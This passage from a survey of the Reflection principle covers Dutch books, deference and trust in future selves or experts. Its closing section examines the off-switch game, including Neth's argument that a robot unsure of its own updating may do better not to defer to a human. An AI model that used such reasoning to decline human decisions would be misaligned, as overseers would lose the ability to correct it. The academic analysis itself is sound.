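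Mahtani applies this to the spaghetti dinner. You suspect, but aren't certain, that you will forget tonight's meal and later have a credence of 0.1 that it was spaghetti. You distrust that future credence, so you violate Reflection, and Briggs would call you self-doubting. Suppose someone will later offer you a bet on what you ate, and your response will show you what your credence is. It is hard to see how learning this could make you incoherent if you weren't already.

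Briggs accepted the verdict in correspondence with Mahtani. On this view, a coherent person must be a "conditionalizer", someone who knows for certain that they will conditionalize. Briggs wrote, "It's not good enough to end up having conditionalized by sheer luck".

Mahtani replies with a chess example. A very reliable chess master tells a spectator that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator knows the rules well enough to work out which player, but can't be bothered, and guesses correctly. Guessing may be irrational, but it doesn't seem incoherent. A more careful spectator might work through the moves quickly and get the right answer, but remain slightly unsure of their reasoning. This spectator isn't a conditionalizer in Briggs's sense either, and calling them incoherent seems unreasonable.

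Mahtani's objection seems right. Briggs introduced the category of self-doubt for people who suspect that they will fail to conditionalize, but the reply classes many of them as incoherent. Anyone who will always know their own credences automatically meets Mahtani's extra condition. For such people, every violation of Reflection that a bookie can exploit counts as incoherent under the test, including a reasonable fear of LSQ. The objection doesn't undermine the distinction between being incoherent and suspecting that you are, but the suppositional test draws that distinction incorrectly.

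Mahtani concluded in 2012 that the two diachronic arguments must either both succeed or both fail. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, from 2015, she argued that a genuine Dutch book must lose the bettor money however we reinterpret the non-logical words in the sentences they bet on. The book for Reflection fails this requirement, because "your later credence is 0.8" could have meant something else. Rescorla objects that people bet on what a sentence means, not on its words, so reinterpreting the sentence produces a different bet.

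### What if the bookie is mistaken?

Rescorla agrees with Mahtani about the suppositional test but offers another way to separate the two arguments. Van Fraassen's bookie has to offer the third bet exactly when your credence in A has become 0.8, so the bookie must know your credence. Suppose that it is 0.8 and A is false, but the bookie thinks your credence is something else. The bookie then doesn't offer the third bet, and you keep your winnings of 70 cents. Briggs found the same gain, but only by leaving out a third bet that you would have made at that world, whereas in Rescorla's case you would make no third bet and would actually keep the money.

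But the bookie can easily get around this ignorance by offering the third bet whatever happens, on the condition that it lapses unless your credence is 0.8. If you know your own credences, you will always find this bet fair, and you will lose 10 cents in every case. The argument therefore depends on whether *you* know your later credence, and Rescorla denies that rational people must know their own credences. He gives the example of a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he isn't confident of it.

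If you can become certain of something false, you can conditionalize while violating Reflection. Suppose that tomorrow you become certain that your credence in A is 0.8, but conditionalizing on this makes your credence 0.6. What you became certain of is then false, so you couldn't conditionalize in this case if you could only become certain of truths. Because your credence is really 0.6, you will refuse to pay 80 cents for a ticket on A, and the bookie's plan will fail.

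The original Dutch book for conditionalization also assumes that nobody mistakes the evidence, but Rescorla shows how to do without it. The bookie makes the bet in which you buy back the ticket on A at the higher price lapse too if E is false. If you have wrongly become certain that E is false, you will think this bet can't cost you anything and accept it. You lose the same amount whether E is true or false, whatever you have become certain of.

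Rescorla also proves that no such book exists against someone who obeys the probability axioms and conditionalizes, even if they violate Reflection. The proof covers situations in which the person becomes certain of exactly one member of their evidence partition, even if that member is false. It doesn't cover memory loss, and so doesn't apply to the spaghetti dinner example.

Rescorla answers Mahtani's case by arguing that a loss is sure only if you can rule out every other outcome from your own point of view. Suppose you don't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, and you bet that they are different objects. You can't win, but nobody would say you had accepted a sure loss in the relevant sense. Similarly, even if you will in fact know your later credence, you should recognize that you might have been wrong about it. Rescorla allows that a bookie may be able to exploit someone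 for whom such an error isn't possible, but he doubts that anyone like this exists.

This establishes Briggs's contrast between conditionalization and Reflection, which the suppositional test failed to do, though Rescorla leaves open whether the betting argument for conditionalization is good. It also requires giving up the assumption of perfect introspection, which Briggs uses to derive Qualified Reflection.

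*Noûs* published Rescorla's paper in 2023 with a reply from van Fraassen, *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023). Van Fraassen defends principles that Rescorla rejects, arguing that managing our opinions has practical requirements. He sees value in Rescorla's results but places them on the border between formal epistemology and theories of cognition. One of his arguments resembles Moore's puzzle. If your credence in something could be 0.4 without your knowing it, you might say that it is 40 percent likely but that you have no idea how likely you think it is.

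### Three ways to arrange the bets

Zollman and Dorst (2025), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, ask how much depends on introspection. In their main example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, you will become certain that it did. If it lands tails, your credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Your credence in heads is 0.5 today, but your expected credence tomorrow is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so you violate Reflection.

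This seems easy to correct. If you notice tomorrow that your credence is still 0.5, you can infer that the coin landed tails. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents who fail to make this inference. The *non-introspective* agent doesn't know that their credence is 0.5. After tails, they think there is a 50% chance that the coin landed heads and they are already certain of it. The *unstable* agent knows that their credence is 0.5, but now thinks the coin may have landed heads without their becoming certain of it, a possibility they gave no credence before the toss.

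Zollman and Dorst test both agents in three betting set-ups. In the *sportsbook*, you post your credences as prices at which the bookie can buy or sell. The bookie buys a $1 ticket on heads from you today for 50 cents. If your price tomorrow is $1, the coin has landed heads, and the bookie collects on the ticket. If your price is still 50 cents, the bookie sells you two tickets on heads, which are worthless because the coin has landed tails. You lose 50 cents either way.

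In the *offered-bets* set-up, you post no prices, but the bookie can learn about your credences from your answers. The bookie buys ten tickets on heads from you today for $5, and tomorrow offers to sell one back for 99 cents. You will accept only if you are certain of heads, in which case you lose $4.99 overall. If you refuse, the bookie offers you twenty tickets for $10, which you accept as fair, and since the coin has landed tails, you lose $5 overall.

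In the *fixed-option* set-up, the bookie must decide today which bets to offer on both days, whatever you do in the meantime. The bookie can still exploit the unstable agent, because the bets can depend on the possibility that the agent first rules out and later takes seriously. This doesn't work against the non-introspective agent, who expects to do at least as well by leaving any decision to their later self.

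| Set-up | What the bookie can respond to | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sportsbook | Your posted prices | Loses | Loses, unless they learn from their own prices |
| Offered bets | Your answers to earlier offers | Loses | Loses, unless they learn from their own answers |
| Fixed options | Nothing | Loses | Safe |

The exceptions in the table do little to defend violations of Reflection. A non-introspective agent who refuses the ticket at 99 cents can infer from the refusal that they aren't certain of heads, and therefore that the coin landed tails. This protects them from the bookie's next offer, but their credences now satisfy Reflection. So in the first two set-ups, either the violation disappears as soon as the agent's actions reveal their credences, or the bookie can exploit it.

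It doesn't follow that you should satisfy Reflection by any available means. You could raise your credence in heads today to 0.75, but if it would then stay at 0.75 after tails, your expected credence tomorrow would rise to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. Raising today's credence further would make the two match only once you were certain that a fair coin will land heads. You could also satisfy Reflection by resolving to ignore the result when the coin lands heads, but you would be throwing away information.

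Zollman and Dorst call the unstable agent incoherent, and their result covers many of the people Briggs wanted to defend. If you are certain that you will know your own credences, a bookie can exploit any violation of Reflection, even with fixed options, including a violation that comes from fearing the drug LSQ. But the loss comes from today's and tomorrow's credences together, so it doesn't show which are at fault. In the LSQ case, the drugged credences are clearly at fault, as Briggs maintains.

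The non-introspective agent's case depends on an assumption Zollman and Dorst make in all three set-ups: people know they will act reliably on their credences. If that is true, you can find out what you think by seeing which bets you accept. They likewise argue that van Fraassen's statement sounds odd because we assume that "40 percent likely" accurately expresses your credence. It isn't strange to say that you would guess 40 percent but might really think 30 or 50.

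Zollman and Dorst suggest that random noise might affect how credences lead to action. If your credence is 0.4, you might still sometimes accept an even bet, so you couldn't be certain from accepting one that your credence was at least 0.5. You could then remain unsure of your own credences, and go on violating Reflection, even after you had acted. But noise also makes it hard to say what a Dutch book is. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails would sometimes turn down one of the bets, so they wouldn't face a sure loss even though their credences are plainly incoherent. One solution is to ask what the person's credences would lead them to do without the noise. But if the person knows that the noise is gone, they can again infer their credences from their actions. Zollman and Dorst leave open what coherence should mean for people who can't make that inference.

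## Letting a future self or a better reasoner decide

Reflection concerns what to believe now, given what you will believe later. In practice, you often have to choose whether to decide now or leave the decision to your future self, who will know more. Leaving it takes more trust than hearing your future self's opinion, because you can correct for bias in an opinion you hear, but a future self who makes the decision will act on the uncorrected opinion.

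### When free information does harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, you can never expect to do worse by getting free information before you choose. Suppose you must choose one act f from a fixed set, and can first find out which member E of your evidence partition is true. Let EU(f) be the expected utility of f by your present credences, and EU(f | E) its expected utility by your present credences conditional on E. Then

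Σ Cr0(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f).

The left side is the value of learning first and then taking the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The act that looks best now will still be available after you learn E. So the best act given E is at least as good, given E, as the act that looks best now, and this remains true when you average over everything you might learn.

"Free" means that getting the information uses up nothing you value and doesn't change your options or the value of each outcome. The proof also assumes that you are certain to conditionalize. The left side is calculated as if you will choose using your present credences conditional on E, so it equals the value of waiting only if you will have those credences.

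Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information* (2023), rejects this assumption and cites Briggs among those who had already argued that people have reason to expect lapses. You might have a stroke, or commit the gambler's fallacy as others do. Even someone who always conditionalizes shouldn't be certain that they always will.

Neth illustrates Good's theorem with a race between horses A and B. You can bet on either horse, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. You think the horses are equally likely to win, so either bet has an expected value of −$0.50, and you do better not to bet. But you can first listen to an accurate weather report. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, and B has a 3/4 chance if the sun shines. Once you know the weather, a bet on the favoured horse has an expected value of 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25, compared with $0 for not betting.

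Now add to Neth's example a chance e that you will misread the report and back the wrong horse. That horse has only a 1/4 chance of winning, so the bet is worth 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 2 = −1.25. The value of looking at the report is then

(1 − e) × 0.25 + e × (−1.25) = 0.25 − 1.5e.

If e is greater than 1/6, it is better not to look. The result is the same if you read the report correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Misreading the report violates Briggs's clause (ii), and drawing the wrong conclusion violates clause (i).

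On the supposition that you will be 75 percent confident in a horse, your credence in that horse now should be 0.75 − 0.5e, whereas Reflection requires 0.75. The bet breaks even at a credence of 2/3. If e is 0.1, your corrected credence is 0.70, so you should look at the report and let your future self bet, even though you violate Reflection. If e is 0.2, the corrected credence is 0.65, and you should not look. Distrust changes what you should do about this bet only if it brings the corrected credence below 2/3.

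But if e is above zero, there is always some bet for which you would do better not to look. Suppose that e is 0.1 and losing the bet costs $2.60 instead of $2, so that the break-even point is about 0.72. Your future self will have a credence of 0.75 and take the bet, but it is a bad bet by your corrected credence of 0.70. Neth proves more generally that if there is any chance you will fail to conditionalize, there is some set of options for which you should refuse free information.

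The proof assumes that outcomes can have any value within some range, and that your lapses are unrelated to which act is best. The second assumption excludes people like an experienced nurse whose hunches go beyond the patient's chart but are usually right. For people the proof covers, doubts about how they will update can never make information more valuable.

Neth thinks this explains some ordinary cases of avoiding information. A teacher who knows that a student got an A on the last essay might give that fact too much weight when marking the next one, so the teacher may do better to mark the essays without seeing the names.

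### Trusting someone with every decision

Handing over a single bet takes much less trust than handing over all your decisions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference using the stronger kind of trust. You *value* the opinions of another person, or of your future self, if, for any decision you might face, you expect to do at least as well by letting those opinions determine your choice as by relying on your own present credences.

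They prove that valuing someone is equivalent to *total trust*. Let Est0(X) be your present estimate of a quantity X, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and Est1(X) the other person's estimate. You totally trust them if, for every quantity X and every number t,

Est0(X | Est1(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Total trust requires that if you suppose the other person's estimate of a quantity is at least t, your own estimate is at least t too. For a single proposition A, the condition is Cr0(A | Cr1(A) ≥ t) ≥ t, where Cr0 is your credence and Cr1 is theirs. You must be confident on the supposition that they are, but you don't have to match their credence exactly, as Reflection requires.

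One of their examples has only two possibilities, which we can treat as a coin having landed heads or tails. Your credence in heads is 0.5. If the coin landed heads, the expert is 90 percent confident of heads, and if it landed tails, the expert is 80 percent confident of tails. Either way, the expert is closer to the truth than you are, so you should be happy to let them make any decision.

Yet you violate Reflection. If you suppose that the expert's credence in heads is 0.9, you can infer that the coin landed heads, so your conditional credence in heads is 1 rather than 0.9. Your expectation of the expert's credence in heads, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, also differs from your own credence of 0.5. The expert must be unsure of their own credences, or they could make the same inference. Dorst and colleagues call such experts *modest*. If an expert is certain of their own credences, valuing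 them on every question is equivalent to satisfying Reflection.

But few people are experts on every question. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on the same paper, gives an example of a forecaster, Alice, whom you trust about rain. She may be completely certain of her own credences. You expect her forecasts to turn out as follows:

| Alice's confidence in rain | How often she has it | Your credence in rain, given her forecast |
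|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

You violate Reflection because you think Alice is slightly overconfident when she gives rain a 75 percent chance. But the times when she is certain and right make up for this, so given that she is *at least* 75 percent confident, your credence in rain is exactly 75 percent. You therefore expect to do at least as well letting her decide any bet about rain as deciding yourself before you hear the forecast. Hearing the forecast and then deciding would be better still, because you could use 70 percent when she announces 75.

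You don't trust Alice with every bet that involves rain. Suppose a bet on rain breaks even at a 72 percent chance of rain and is called off unless Alice's forecast is exactly 75 percent. Alice would accept this bet, but you wouldn't want her to. The bet depends on her forecast as well as on the weather, and you don't think she is an expert on how good her forecasts are.

Dorst and colleagues also show that you value someone exactly when you expect their estimates to be at least as accurate as yours. This must hold on every measure of accuracy by which people always expect their own estimates to do better than any other particular estimate. Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof for accuracy over all quantities together. Dorst and colleagues' result also explains why Zollman and Dorst's non-introspective agent is safe from a bookie who must fix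 the options in advance, since such a bookie can exploit you only if you don't value your future self.

A weaker standard, which Dorst and colleagues call New Reflection, resembles Elga's rule for gurus. You should adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning their own credences. You can satisfy this rule even if the expert's judgment is terrible. Suppose your future self will be 80 percent confident of whichever side the coin did not land on. If you both learned that their credence in heads was 0.2, you would both conclude that the coin had landed heads, as New Reflection requires. But your future self, who doesn't know their own credences, would still lose every bet at even odds on the coin.

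Distorted Reflection handles this case if you only hear your future self's opinion. If their credence in heads is 0.2, D is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so you should be certain of heads. But the correction doesn't help if your future self places the bet, because they will act on the 0.2.

### A reasoner with better standards

The arithmetic behind Distorted Reflection works just as well if Cr1 is a friend's credence function instead of your future one. Clause (i) of Qualified Reflection is harder to apply to other people, because it requires their conditional credences to match yours.

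Suppose a friend hears the same weather report as you but thinks horse B does better in the rain. If the report forecasts rain, your friend conditionalizes perfectly on this true evidence and bets on B. You think B has only a 1/4 chance, so letting your friend bet is worth −1.25 to you. As Neth notes, Good pointed out in 1974 that his argument doesn't work when you are deciding whether *someone else* should learn more before choosing.

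Suppose your friend is a trainer who has often watched both horses run on wet ground. Clause (i) still fails, but the trainer's opinion, like the nurse's hunch, is now evidence in itself. Given both rain and the trainer's confidence in B, your credence in B might be 3/4. If the trainer's own credence is also 3/4, then D is zero, and you should let the trainer bet. Clause (i) is only part of a sufficient condition for full trust, so someone can violate it by having better standards than yours as well as worse ones. A future self who has trained for years in a subject you know little about can violate it by having better standards, and so can the student at William James University if studying there improves their judgment.

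But you can't use D_r or valuing to determine whether someone's standards are better than yours or only different, since both depend on your present credences. If you are convinced that a wise person is a fool, you will calculate a large D and refuse to let them decide. A reply in the comments on *Local Trust* accepts this consequence, saying that whether you trust Alice depends on how you would respond to her forecasts, not on whether they are accurate.

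A track record can help, because you can compare the trainer's past predictions with the results without first agreeing about how horses run in the rain. It helps much less with a question like whether God exists, where you can't check anyone's past answers.

### A self that has only thought longer

Your judgment can also improve just because you have had more time to think. The probability axioms don't allow for this, because they require you to be certain of every logical and mathematical truth already. An ordinary person might think there is a 10 percent chance that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 and expect to find out by calculating it, whereas a perfectly coherent person would already know.

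*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a *logical inductor*, a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. The probabilities serve as prices for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true. The procedure qualifies as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. This requirement is weaker than immunity to Dutch books. A bookie who has proved a theorem that you haven't can easily exploit you, even if you have reasoned well.

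Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for a statement comes to match its expectation of its own later probability. This isn't enough for trust. A reasoner could give a statement a probability of 0.5 while being certain that its later self will reach exactly the wrong conclusion, and the two would still match. They therefore prove a stronger result, the *self-trust theorem*. For a statement φ, it is roughly

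P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". This has the same one-sided form as total trust in a single proposition.

The rough version does not hold for the statement "My later probability for this statement will be less than p". If you suppose that the later probability will be greater than p, the statement must be false, so its probability on that supposition is 0. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one, so that the reasoner has only approximate information about its later probability.

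The theorem gives some support to trusting a self that has thought for longer, but it holds only in the long run. The paper gives only poor bounds on how long that takes, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a particular question on a particular day. It also concerns single statements, whereas total trust applies to estimates of every quantity. The earlier and later selves follow the same procedure throughout, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who might take a drug like LSQ.

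### A machine that lets a human decide

Briggs's paper does not discuss AI, but Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) raises similar doubts about a proposal for keeping AI systems under human control. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot wants to satisfy a person's preferences but isn't sure what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose it is considering an expensive hotel booking and thinks the booking's value to the person is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the robot asks, the person has a 60 percent chance of agreeing, and the bookings they would agree to are worth 30 on average, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does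 worse by deferring to a rational person. Neth objects that this result assumes the robot is certain to conditionalize and reads the person's preferences correctly. Exact conditionalization is often too hard to compute, and an advanced robot would probably realize that its updating might go wrong.

Misread preferences can matter even if they are rare. If the booking's value is instead between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. With a chance e that the person's answer doesn't reflect their real preference, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the robot does better not to defer if e is above about 1.2 percent. It would still lose nothing by hearing an answer it was free to ignore. Neth argues that whether such a robot is right not to defer depends on its prior beliefs about what people want, which are probably as hard to specify correctly as the preferences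 themselves.

Other work from 2025 examines when deferring makes sense. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a version of the game in which the robot learns from the person's choices. They prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person, but stays under that of a person with limited rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers when a person should delegate to an AI agent. Delegating every possible decision requires total trust, which the authors think is rarely justified in practice, so they develop weaker conditions for delegating in particular contexts.
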